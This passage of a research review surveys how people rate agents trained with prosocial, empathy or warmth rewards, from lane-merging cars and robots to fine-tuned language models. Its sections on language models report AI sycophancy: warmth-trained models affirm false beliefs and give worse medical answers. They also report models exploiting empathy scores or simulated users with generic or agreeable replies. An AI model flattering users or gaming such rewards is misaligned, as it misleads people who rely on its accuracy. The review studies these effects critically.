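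When two drivers need the same stretch of road, one can show consideration by letting the other go first. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, studied this in a simulation where a participant's car and an automated car start in adjacent lanes and must swap lanes before the road ends. The automated car chose its moves to maximise a joint reward that combined its own reward with the human driver's, as in Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula. Here α is the weight on the car's own reward, so the car is selfish when α is 1 and selfless when α is 0. The car used the formula to plan its moves while driving and had not been trained on it.

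Nineteen licensed drivers steered with a keyboard while viewing the road from above. They did not know that the other car was automated. Each completed 18 trials, with α set at random to one of six values from 0 to 1. After every trial they answered "Was the other car considerate of your goals?" with "yes", "no" or "don't know". The researchers had explained that considerate drivers change their behaviour to benefit others, so this question comes closer than most to measuring the virtue that the reward was supposed to produce.

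As α rose from 0.2 to 1, participants called the car considerate less and less often. They merged fastest when α was 0.6 and failed to reach their lane in only 4.3% of those trials, compared with 10.3% when α was 0.2, but they called the car considerate more often when α was 0.2. This suggests that they were judging how the car drove, not just their own success. The evidence is modest, since there were only about 54 trials for each value of α and Bansal and colleagues report no statistical test of these answers.

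The selfless car, with α at 0, seemed the least considerate of all. A car gets a reward of about 1 per time step in the middle of its target lane and 0 in the other lane. Once the participant has changed lanes, the joint reward depends on what the automated car does next:

| α | Automated car also changes lanes | Automated car stays in its old lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
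| 0 | 1 | 1 |

At 0, neither lane was better for the car, so the program chose between them at random. The car drifted back and forth and failed to reach its target lane in 52.2% of trials. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people call a driver considerate only if the driver seems rational. Participants also failed in 15.2% of trials with this car, more than with any other, so some may have said "no" because it got in their way.

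Researchers have also trained cars with a prosocial reward. For example, Crosato, Shum and colleagues used SVO to train a car to drive near pedestrians (*Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, 2022). There seem to be few, if any, published studies in which people rated such cars. In an experiment in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020), participants changed lanes after being told that an automated car would be more or less aggressive than they were. The researchers varied only the participants' belief about the car's altruism and recorded how they then drove.

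Other studies of automated cars did collect people's opinions, but without a prosocial reward. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, found that people preferred a car with a "social cohesion" reward, which favours copying nearby drivers whether or not this benefits those drivers. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, had 50 people drive in virtual reality and meet automated cars at intersections. One car always tried to yield, one never did, and one responded to the participant's driving using a model built from human driving data. Participants felt less stress with the responsive car than with the other two, so a car that generously yields every time may not be the easiest for people to deal with.

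## Language models trained to sound empathetic or warm

Most of the agents in the previous sections earned their rewards from events in a game or a task, such as points, successful landings or equal deals. A conversation with somebody who is upset has no score, so researchers who want a language model to respond well need another source of reward. Several have used a measure of how empathetic or warm the model's text sounds. "Empathy" here means a number that a program assigns to a piece of writing, rather than a weight on another player's reward.

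### An empathy score for peer support

*Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an early case, a model called PARTNER trained to rewrite replies from TalkLife, a website where people with mental health problems get support from other users. PARTNER reads a post and a reply to it, then adds sentences to the reply or replaces existing ones. In one example, a user fears having lost their two best friends, and the reply is "What happened between you two?" PARTNER added "That's awful" before this question and "What caused you to break?" after it.

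The empathy score comes from a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. It gives a reply 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: expressing emotions such as compassion, showing an understanding of the other person's feelings, and asking about those feelings. The total runs from 0 to 6. The classifier is right about 80% of the time. PARTNER learned by reinforcement learning from this reward:

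reward = change in empathy score + 10 × fluency + 0.1 × coherence + 0.1 × relevance

If the original reply scores 1 and the rewritten one scores 3, the first term is 2. Fluency is roughly the average probability that a general language model assigns to each word. It was about 0.14 for PARTNER's replies, so even with its large weight it added only about 1.4 points. Coherence measures whether a new sentence fits the sentences around it, and relevance measures how closely the reply relates to the post it answers.

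Sharma and colleagues added the relevance term because a model could otherwise raise its score by telling everyone "I understand how you feel". MIME, an earlier program for empathetic conversation, gave similar replies to most posts. It told the person who feared losing two friends, "That is a good thing to do." It still raised the empathy score by 1.21 points on average, second only to PARTNER's 1.64.

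Because the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement, the rise of 1.64 points mainly shows that the training worked as intended. The human ratings are better evidence. Six graduate students in clinical psychology compared pairs of replies to the same post, with 50 to 100 examples for each program, and chose which reply was more empathic, which was more fluent and which was more specific. They found PARTNER's replies more empathic than those of all four competing programs. But when they compared PARTNER's rewrites with human experts' rewrites of the same replies, they preferred the experts' about 80% to 90% of the time.

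Unlike the experiments with games and negotiations, this one asked people about the virtue that the reward named, which was empathy. But the students judged only which text was more empathic, not whether its author cared about anyone, and they weren't the people seeking support. On TalkLife, someone who received a rewritten message would probably credit its empathy to the user who sent it.

### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

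In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the classifier with a language model that plays a user with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish about how the conversation should go. After each reply from the model being trained, the simulator works out how the user would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward for the conversation is the final score divided by 100.

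This training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, from 13.3 to 79.2. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4 on the same test.

Wang and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained model. Simulated users supplied both the training reward and the test score, and a language model also made the more detailed assessments of empathy. The researchers call the rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives each score through set reasoning steps, but a real user might still feel differently. They also cite earlier research in which the simulator's scores correlated strongly with an established psychological questionnaire. This correlation may weaken after training, because training favours any reply that scores well, including replies that the simulator overrates.

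The choice of simulator mattered a great deal. Wang and colleagues compared their ordinary simulated user with a more reserved one. The ordinary user may respond well to general encouragement even if the reply misses what they wanted. The reserved user reveals less and responds well only if the reply addresses the hidden wish. These are the scores for models that wrote out their reasoning before replying:

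| | Tested with the ordinary user | Tested with the reserved user |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with the ordinary user** | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| **Trained with the reserved user** | 66.4 | 44.7 |

The best model lost about 20 points when the simulated user became harder to please. The drop doesn't prove that the model had learned to exploit the ordinary user's weaknesses, since a reserved person is harder for anyone to comfort. But we can infer little about real people from a score of 79.2 unless we know which simulated user they resemble, and the researchers did not test this.

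In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong, and their hidden wish is for the other person to agree. The model gets a higher reward if it agrees, whether or not the user was at fault. In another 66 scenarios, the user wants a critical analysis of what went wrong, so a model that flattered everyone would not do well overall. But in both cases the reward depends on satisfying the user's wish, which may be for something that won't help them.

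### Fine-tuning models for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) examine how learning to sound warm affects a model's other qualities. They define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. This definition draws on the same psychological theory as the Coins ratings of "warm" and "well-intentioned".

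For their preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style. Their instructions, included in the preprint, asked for caring language, validation of the user's feelings and an inclusive "we", with all factual content unchanged. They then trained the five models on the rewritten replies. This training involves no prosocial reward term, because the model is not rewarded for how a user responds.

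To check that the models had become warmer, they used an automatic measure based on how people talk in close relationships:

warmth = log (probability of the text after "My friend said" ÷ probability after "The stranger said")

The full measure also includes other pairs, such as "mentor" and "examiner", and uses probabilities from GPT-2, an early language model. A text that is equally likely in both settings scores 0, and one that is twice as likely from a friend scores about 0.7. All five models' scores rose sharply during training. In the 2026 version, the researchers add that human raters also perceived the trained models' outputs as warmer than the original models'.

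They then gave the original and warm models questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The warm models made more mistakes, especially when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief:

| Question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
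| No additions | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |
| User expresses emotion and states a false belief | 12.1 |

Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', but it was already about 7 points higher when users offered no opinion. The false belief therefore accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points. Warmth training seems to have made the models less accurate in general as well as more agreeable.

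The Oxford Internet Institute's web page on the research (2026) gives an example of a warm but incorrect answer. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models explain that this is a hoax, but a warm model might answer that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the change in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker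 and less consistent effect.

All five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use training methods that balance warmth and accuracy better. They suggest rewarding both, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. Their results show that warmth of this kind can leave users worse off. The training that made models sound better-intentioned also made their medical answers worse, which a user who doesn't know the right answer can't easily notice. In Coins, the agents that seemed warm had at least spared participants' coins.

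### Training on an estimate of people's judgments

The reward in Coins was based on points, so the researchers needed an experiment to find out whether participants would see the agents as warm. When a language model's reward comes from an empathy classifier or a simulated user's mood, the reward is already an estimate of how people will judge the model. If people then find the trained model empathetic, this mainly shows that the estimate was good.

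A match between the reward and people's judgments is partly built in, and it doesn't show that the model is concerned for the user. A model could learn the same caring sentences from a reward for keeping people on a website. To find out whether the training benefits users, researchers would have to measure something besides people's impressions of the replies, such as whether the advice was correct or whether people were coping better a month later.

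A model trained to optimise the estimate may learn to exploit the estimate's errors, for example by sending everyone the same sympathetic sentence if that earns a high empathy score. Even a perfect estimate of what people like could train a model to agree too readily, because people often like to be agreed with. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human raters may unintentionally reward warmth over correctness, and so teach models to put harmony before honesty. They also note that OpenAI reversed an update to its chatbot's personality over concerns about sycophancy.

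The essay *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy can't depend only on the recipient's attitude, because a parent's empathy for a child has value whether or not the child recognises it as genuine. By the same reasoning, a high empathy rating doesn't show that the one being rated has any empathy.

People may not distinguish a machine's empathy from general goodwill. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of AI empathy perception on employees' prosocial behavior*, surveyed 400 employees of eight Chinese companies and found that those who perceived more empathy in AI also perceived more warmth a month later. But one of the warmth items was "An AI capable of empathy would be good-natured", so the questionnaire didn't fully separate the two. The survey also didn't compare systems with different training.

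### Telling people that an AI wrote the reply

People often rate text from language models as more empathetic than text from human professionals when they don't know who wrote it. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* covers eight studies that measured empathy, and in most of them the models did at least as well as physicians. In one, clinicians who did not know the source rated answers to 195 patients' questions. They judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' answers. In another, 64 patients rated ChatGPT's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy on average, and the physicians' answers 2.70.

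People rate replies as less empathic when they believe a machine wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received replies. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. These participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did, and felt better after reading them. The effect appeared with several language models and with long and short replies. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller experiment in which students rated therapy transcripts.

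*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment in which three groups of about 350 people read medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. People who saw the human label rated the advice as more empathic than those who saw the AI label, by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.42). This is a small difference. A randomly chosen person who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

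These experiments separate the agent's behaviour from people's beliefs about it better than the game experiments do. The label changes while the quality of the text stays the same, so a lower rating must come from what people believe about the author.

It is less clear which belief matters. Rubin and colleagues found that the label had most of its effect on replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This suggests that people are fairly willing to accept that a machine has worked out how they feel (cognitive empathy), but less willing to accept that it cares (motivational empathy). However, participants in the medical advice experiment may simply have thought less of advice from a machine, at least when it concerned their health. The AI label lowered ratings of reliability by 0.28 standard deviations, almost exactly as much as it lowered ratings of empathy,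 and made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand.

Human involvement did not remove the penalty. People rated advice from a human working with an AI 0.26 standard deviations less empathic than advice from a human alone, and about the same as advice from an AI alone. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, participants who suspected that an AI had helped to write a supposedly human reply also found it less empathic. Tools like PARTNER, which help people rewrite their messages, may make a message sound more empathetic, but the recipient may value it less if they learn about the help.

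Labelling a message as AI-written makes people respond to it less favourably, but this doesn't always outweigh the advantage of AI-written text. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, varied the real author and the stated author separately. AI messages made recipients feel more heard than human messages did, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, say these two effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were accurate. In their own four experiments, with 556 participants, people rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones even when they knew which were which. But these participants were judging replies to someone else, and it may matter less to people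 whether a machine cares when the problem isn't their own.

People's choices also differ from their ratings. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* states its main result in its title. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* describes the same preference for human empathy across several studies, including cases where people had to wait for a human reply. In Coins, by contrast, participants tended to choose the co-players they had rated as warmer.

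## Agents that seem warm or fair without a prosocial reward

A scripted agent follows rules that a programmer wrote by hand. It has no training reward, so if people find it warm or fair, a prosocial reward can't be necessary for that judgment. Some results with trained agents also suggest this. Participants came fairly close to liking one selfish negotiator as much as the fair ones, and random moves made the selfish agent in Coins seem warmer. With a scripted agent, researchers can program generous or even-handed behaviour directly.

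### A selfish or unselfish puzzle partner

In *A Social Cognition Perspective on Human–Computer Trust* (Kulms and Kopp, 2018), 80 German students played a puzzle game similar to Tetris with a computer partner. Each round offered two blocks. A T-shaped block earned 5 points for whoever placed it, and a U-shaped block, which was harder to fit in, earned 10. The participant suggested a block to the partner, the partner placed one of the two, and the participant got the other. Both players also received a bonus if they completed enough rows together.

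The unselfish partner took whichever block the participant suggested. The selfish partner always took the U-block, which gave it 10 points and the participant 5. Kulms and Kopp varied skill separately. The skilled partner put each block in the best position its program could find, and the unskilled partner put it in the worst. Each participant played with one of the four resulting partners.

Participants then received four tokens and decided how many to give to the partner, knowing that each token would double in value. They believed that the partner faced the same choice. Kulms and Kopp used the number of tokens as a measure of trust. Afterwards, participants rated the partner on pairs of adjectives such as "cold–warm" and "unintelligent–intelligent", and on how trustworthy it was. The warmth and competence scores here are in standard deviations above or below the average:

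| Partner | Warmth | Competence | Trust shown with tokens (1–5) | Rated trustworthiness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselfish, skilled | 1.14 | 0.60 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Unselfish, unskilled | −0.33 | −0.61 | 2.45 | 2.15 |
| Selfish, skilled | −0.20 | 0.32 | 2.50 | 2.71 |
| Selfish, unskilled | −0.62 | −0.30 | 2.10 | 1.99 |

Among the skilled partners, participants judged the unselfish one 1.34 standard deviations warmer than the selfish one and trusted it much more. The two programs differed only in one rule about which block to take. Among the unskilled partners, selfishness made no significant difference to perceived warmth or trust.

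Lack of skill made both partners in the puzzle game seem colder. An unskilled partner made the joint bonus impossible and chose the worst position every time, which could look like sabotage. Kulms and Kopp note that a player might play badly on purpose to hurt the other's score. In Coins, by contrast, clumsiness probably helped the selfish agent's ratings by sparing participants some coins.

The selfish partner kept the more valuable block and ignored the participant's advice whenever the participant suggested the other one. People might resent either behavior, and the ratings don't show which mattered more. Participants received €5 for taking part, so the lost points were probably worth little to them outside the game.

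Warmth also statistically accounted for most of the link between unselfishness and trust. Trust in the unselfish partners was about 0.9 points higher on the five-point token measure, but only 0.2 points higher after Kulms and Kopp controlled for warmth. However, participants gave the tokens before they rated the partner, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match what they had given.

### Two robots in the same band

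*Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams* (Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2019) also used robots that followed fixed rules, but each participant played with both a prosocial and a selfish robot in the same game. Seventy employees of a large energy company each formed an imaginary band with the two robots and released five albums. Between albums, every player improved one of two skills. Improving their instrument skill made the band's albums more likely to succeed, while improving their marketing skill raised only their own income from a successful album. The prosocial robot always improved its instrument skill, and the selfish robot always improved its marketing.

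By the last album, the prosocial robot could roll five dice towards the album's quality and the selfish robot only one. Fair dice would have added an average of 17.5 points for the prosocial robot and 3.5 for the selfish one. But the researchers had secretly fixed the dice so that each band alternated between failure and success for the first four albums. The fifth album succeeded for some participants and failed for others. After three failures, every player lost all the money they had earned.

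Participants rated the prosocial robot's social attributes more positively than the selfish robot's, whether the band won or lost. They rated both robots after the same game, so their final score alone can't explain the difference, though they may have considered how much each robot had helped or hurt that score.

Unlike the selfish agents in Coins, the selfish robot didn't seem more competent than the prosocial one, though the researchers had expected it to because it earned more. The two robots seemed equally competent after a win, and the prosocial one seemed more competent after a loss. Participants also preferred the prosocial robot as a future partner, but only after a loss. Correia and colleagues suggest that people in a team judge competence by what a member contributes to the group.

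The puzzle game and the band game show that an agent's behaviour can make it seem warm without a prosocial reward. The reward can still affect how people judge a trained agent, because it is one of the causes of the agent's behaviour. A designer who can't write good rules for a complicated game may need a prosocial reward to produce behaviour that people find warm.

### A robot that divides its help

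Most experiments with trained agents didn't ask participants about fairness, but *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024) did. Forty people each played three two-minute rounds of the arcade game Space Invaders against a robot named Shutter, and earned a dollar for each round they won. A second robot, a small humanoid named Nao, helped the players by shooting enemies on their side of the screen, which added to their scores.

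In the first round, Nao switched sides after every ten enemies, so both players got equal help. In each of the other two rounds, it helped only one player for a full minute and divided its help equally for the other minute. The one-sided minute came early in one round and late in the other. Nao favoured the participant in half of the sessions and Shutter in the other half. The average ratings were:

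| | Equal help | Early unfairness | Late unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nao's support towards me was fair" (1–5) | 3.48 | 1.60 | 1.63 |
| Moral trust in Nao | 4.21 | 2.55 | 2.64 |

Every participant played the round with equal help first, so the order of the rounds could explain part of the drop. The ratings within each round are more convincing. Participants watched a recording of the round and rated Nao's fairness near the beginning, in the middle and at the end. In the round with late unfairness, the average rating fell from 3.28 after a minute of equal help to 1.82 after the one-sided minute that followed. In the round with early unfairness, the average had already fallen to 1.92 by the middle and did not clearly recover.

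People also considered unequal help unfair when they benefited from it. Participants whom Nao favoured gave higher fairness ratings across the three rounds than those who saw it favour Shutter (2.45 against 1.96), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The overall averages for the unequal rounds were so low that the favoured half can have given those rounds an average of at most about 2.3 out of 5, even if everyone else gave the lowest possible rating, 1.

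Other judgments depended more on who benefited. Participants felt closer to Nao and trusted its performance more when it favoured them. Bias made up 23.4% of their explanations for its behaviour when Nao favoured Shutter, but only 10.9% when it favoured them. People can evidently feel close to a robot that helps them and still consider its help unfair.

Many participants doubted that a robot could be moral. On the trust questionnaire, they could mark any quality as not applicable to Nao, and on average they did so for 41.4% of the moral items, compared with 5.2% of the performance items. Claure and colleagues report that more than 30% of participants considered the moral scales inapplicable. The moral-trust averages therefore leave out a large share of the possible answers.

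Participants whom Nao had favoured rejected the moral items more often (in 50.4% of cases, against 32.5% for the others), perhaps because they were less inclined to see a moral problem in help that had benefited them. The high rates in both groups also suggest that some people distinguish between a fair act and a fair character, since they were willing to say whether Nao's help was fair but not to describe Nao itself in moral terms.

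### A fairness rule added to an unchanged reward

A rule that limits a learning agent's choices can also make it divide things more equally. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, tested this with 282 people, who played Tetris online in pairs. Each game had 30 turns, and in each turn an algorithm decided which player would control the next seven pieces.

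The algorithm was a multi-armed bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results which one pays best. Its reward was the chosen player's average score per turn. Once an ordinary bandit has learned which option is better, it rarely goes back to the others, so a weaker player could end up mostly watching. The researchers therefore guaranteed each player a minimum share of the turns:

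| Guaranteed share for each player | Turns fixed in advance | Turns left to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 in every 4 | 2 in every 4 |
| 33% | 2 in every 3 | 1 in every 3 |
| 50% | All | None |

The weaker players trusted the system significantly more when it guaranteed them 33% of the turns than when it guaranteed 25%. The more equal division didn't lower the teams' scores, as the researchers had expected, and the median score was higher.

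The algorithm had no score of its own and learned only from how well people played, so its reward was not selfish in the usual sense. But the reward included nothing about equality and was the same in all three versions, so the difference in the weaker players' trust came from the rule. The stricter rule also gave these players more turns, and they may have trusted the system more for that reason, whether or not they thought it was fair.

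### A robot that explores its own movements

In *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that performed no useful task. Twenty-four people each spent about ten minutes at a round table with a small ball-shaped robot, modelled on BB-8 from *Star Wars*, which they could nudge with a wand. There were no points to win, and the participants' only task was to find out whether two versions of the robot behaved differently.

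One version had an "intrinsic motivation", which means that its objective did not depend on completing any outside task. It continually adjusted its own control program to increase this quantity:

predictive information = uncertainty about the next sensor readings − uncertainty that remains once the previous readings are known

Suppose a sensor has two readings. If both occur equally often and each reading determines the next, the result is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the readings are random, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If the robot stands still and the reading never changes, it is 0 − 0 = 0. The robot therefore does best by moving in ways that are varied but predictable. The formula resembles the one for empowerment, but it doesn't include a human partner's options.

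The robot's objective had no social content. Its sensors measured only its own acceleration, rotation and wheel speed, so a participant's nudge registered only as a change in its motion. Participants still rated the version that kept adapting 0.83 points warmer, on a seven-point scale, than a version that reacted to its sensors but had stopped adapting (p = 0.007). The two versions seemed equally competent to participants.

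Participants may have been responding to how lively the robot was. They also found the adapting version more animated and more humanlike, and it could wobble and roll backwards, while the other version only moved forwards. An earlier exploratory study, *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn, 2019), found a similar difference in warmth, but it was not statistically significant. The adapting robot in that study seemed less intelligent than the comparison version, partly because it could not sense the edge of the table, and when it rolled towards participants they thought it was suicidal rather than friendly.

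A third experiment made the robots' movements more alike. In *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior*, Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge (2020) had 36 people try three versions of the robot. Two versions could also sense how far away the wand was, so the participant's movements affected what they sensed. One of these adapted during the session, while the other replayed adjustments from an earlier run. Participants rated the adapting version slightly warmer, although the two moved in much the same way. The objective still gave no weight to what the participant wanted or gained.

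No version was a clear favourite, but participants tended to choose the one they had personally rated warmest or most competent. These ratings predicted their choices better than likeability ratings did. In Coins, people who preferred a warm co-player could have been choosing one that treated them well, but people choosing between versions of the ball-shaped robot had no such reason. The "warmth" in the robot experiments may be closer to seeming alive and responsive than to meaning well, especially since the researchers used a six-item scale designed for robots instead of the questions from Coins.

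### Human partners and language models

People tend to judge artificial partners less favourably than human ones, even when both perform equally well. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies that compared the two. Participants found the artificial partners less likeable and less competent, by a small to medium margin, but did not trust them significantly less. The gap in likeability was large in games and not significant when the two partners looked alike.

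An agent in a game therefore probably starts at a disadvantage, whatever reward it learned from. A person who made the same moves as the prosocial agents in Coins might have seemed warmer. Participants in the combined studies also saw artificial partners as less capable of acting intentionally, which could be one reason so many people thought moral terms did not apply to Nao.

General-purpose language models may be an exception to the usual reluctance to cooperate with machines. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or with another person. Participants cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat with it, and in 84% when they could chat once before each game. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with a person,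 though this gap was no longer clear in the last three games.

Participants cooperated with the model even though it had not been trained for the game. It opened at least nine out of ten games by cooperating and rarely defected first. Anwar and Georgalos measured people's choices but did not ask them to rate the model, so it is unclear whether participants thought it kind or fair, or just found it predictable. The model is also not a clear example of an agent without a prosocial reward, because companies train such models partly on people's judgments of their replies.

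In another experiment, participants did rate an "AI" player, but it was a simple script. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of three people and one program, which they labelled as either a human or an AI. Each player had 100 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared account. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so a player got back only 0.375 tokens for each token contributed. One version of the program always contributed everything, another matched the group's previous average, and a third contributed nothing.

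Neither the label nor the program's strategy significantly affected how much participants contributed. Participants saw only the group's total, which made it hard to tell what any one player had done. Those in the groups with an "AI" still described it as trustworthy and fair, although they saw it more as a tool than as a teammate. Mutzner and colleagues report these opinions for all three strategies together. For about a third of the participants, the AI player had never contributed any tokens.

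## What the judgments follow: reward, behaviour or the player's own gain

People have given good ratings to agents with prosocial rewards, but also to scripted partners, a selfish negotiator and a ball-shaped robot that only explored its own movements. There are three possible explanations. People may work out from an agent's moves what its reward favours, and rate it accordingly. They may respond to how the agent treats them, whatever reward lies behind the treatment. Or they may think well of an agent that leaves them better off. To tell these apart, an experiment has to change the reward, the behaviour or the participant's own payoff while the other two stay the same. Few experiments have done this even in part:

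| Experiment | Name given to the quality | Reward or rule | What people judged | What they knew | What varied separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins (McKee and colleagues) | Prosocial | Both players' points, weighted by SVO | Warmth, competence | Apparently nothing about the reward | Random moves changed behaviour and payoff but not reward; Study 2 changed only the payoffs |
| Prisoner's dilemma (McKee and colleagues) | Reward alignment | Own tokens, minus a penalty for missing a target split | Warmth, competence | What the agent valued | Description alone at the first rating |
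| Deal or No Deal (Chawla and colleagues) | Fair | Own points, minus a penalty for inequality | Liking, satisfaction | Not what the items were worth to the agent | Training partner changed behaviour and payoff but not reward |
| Lunar Lander | Empowerment | Landing, plus the pilot's options | Control, help, preference | Not how the copilots differed | Nothing |
| Honor of Kings | Human gain | Winning, plus the partner's extra achievements | Behaviour, help, enjoyment, preference | That teammates would help them | Personal achievements rose while wins did not |
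| Lane merging | Collaborative | Both drivers' rewards, used for planning | Whether the car was considerate | Not that the car was automated | Ratings and merging success partly diverged |
| Cookie decorating | Fairness | Balance of skills and preferences | Fairness | That the teammate was a person (untrue) | Nothing |
| PARTNER's rewritten replies | Empathy | Mainly a classifier's empathy score | Which reply was more empathic | The post and both replies | Raters had nothing to gain |
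| Puzzle game | Unselfish | Script | Warmth, competence, trust | That the partner also had tokens to give (untrue) | Skill |
| Space Invaders with Nao | Fair | Script | Fairness, trust | How Nao had divided its help | Who benefited |
| Ball-shaped robot | None | Predictability of its own sensor readings | Warmth, competence | That versions might differ | Behaviour, with no payoff at stake |

None of these agents was trained with Jaques and colleagues' reward for influencing other players. Ratings of agents trained with it would be informative, because this reward can lead to helpful behaviour even though it ignores whether those players benefit.

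### The case that people track the reward

When researchers varied the reward, participants' ratings usually changed with it. Participants rated the prosocial agents in Coins much warmer than the selfish ones, and liked the fair negotiators better than most of the selfish ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, warmth ratings followed the order of the three alignment levels. These experiments used different games, reward formulas and questions, so a quirk of one design can't explain all the results.

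People can track a reward without knowing its formula. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) count people as understanding a robot's objective if they grasp its trade-offs well enough to predict what it will do in a new situation.

Behaviour is also normally good evidence of motive. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), a paper about robots that learn what people want by asking questions, cites cognitive science research on how naturally people read goals into a robot's motion. If a robot arm heads straight for a cup, people infer that its goal is to reach the cup. Acts that leave the actor worse off, such as repeatedly passing up an easy point in Coins, are stronger evidence.

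The second Coins study also fits the explanation that people judge agents by their aims. Participants found the selfish agents as cold as before, even though the agents' pickups now added to participants' scores. McKee and colleagues interpret their prisoner's dilemma results similarly, writing that participants seemed motivated to infer whether an AI system's incentives matched their own.

The main weakness of the case is that researchers have compared so few rewards. They tested two SVO angles in Coins and three in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents at 0° and 45° behave so differently in Coins that a player who reacted only to losing coins would give much the same ratings as one who correctly inferred the reward.

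### Results that fit the other explanations better

Several results are easier to explain if people respond to what an agent does than if they simply detect its reward. Random moves made the selfish agent in Coins seem warmer. One selfish negotiator that had practised against a stubborn partner was nearly as well liked as the fair ones. In the lane-merging experiment, the car that gave all its weight to the other driver's reward seemed the least considerate, because it drifted between lanes.

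A less noticed analysis of the Coins data also bears on this. McKee and colleagues tried to predict which co-player a participant would prefer from the identities of the agents alone. An agent's identity fixes both its reward and how often it moves at random, so this prediction uses everything the researchers had varied. The participants' own ratings still did better:

| R² when predicting preferences from | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
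|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents the participant met | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| The participant's warmth and competence ratings | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

People who met the same agents formed different impressions of them, and these differences helped to predict their choices. Some will have seen different play, since the coins appear at random. Others may have interpreted similar play differently, like the participants who attributed a prosocial agent's restraint to niceness, caution or stupidity.

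Participants' own gain also mattered, though more clearly for preferences than for judgments of character. McKee and colleagues put warmth, competence and score into a single model. In Study 1, an increase of one standard deviation in warmth multiplied the odds of preferring a co-player by 3.02, and the same increase in score multiplied them by 2.13. The figures were 5.56 and 1.50 in Study 2, and 2.27 and 1.47 in Study 3. Participants tended to prefer the co-player with whom they had scored more, even when they found two co-players equally warm.

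There is less evidence that people call an agent warm or fair because they gained from it. The stable warmth ratings in the first two Coins studies count against this, and people whom Nao favoured felt closer to it but still rated its one-sided help as unfair. A player's own gain may therefore affect whether they like an agent, or want it as a partner, more than how they judge its character.

### Why the same behaviour can come from different rewards

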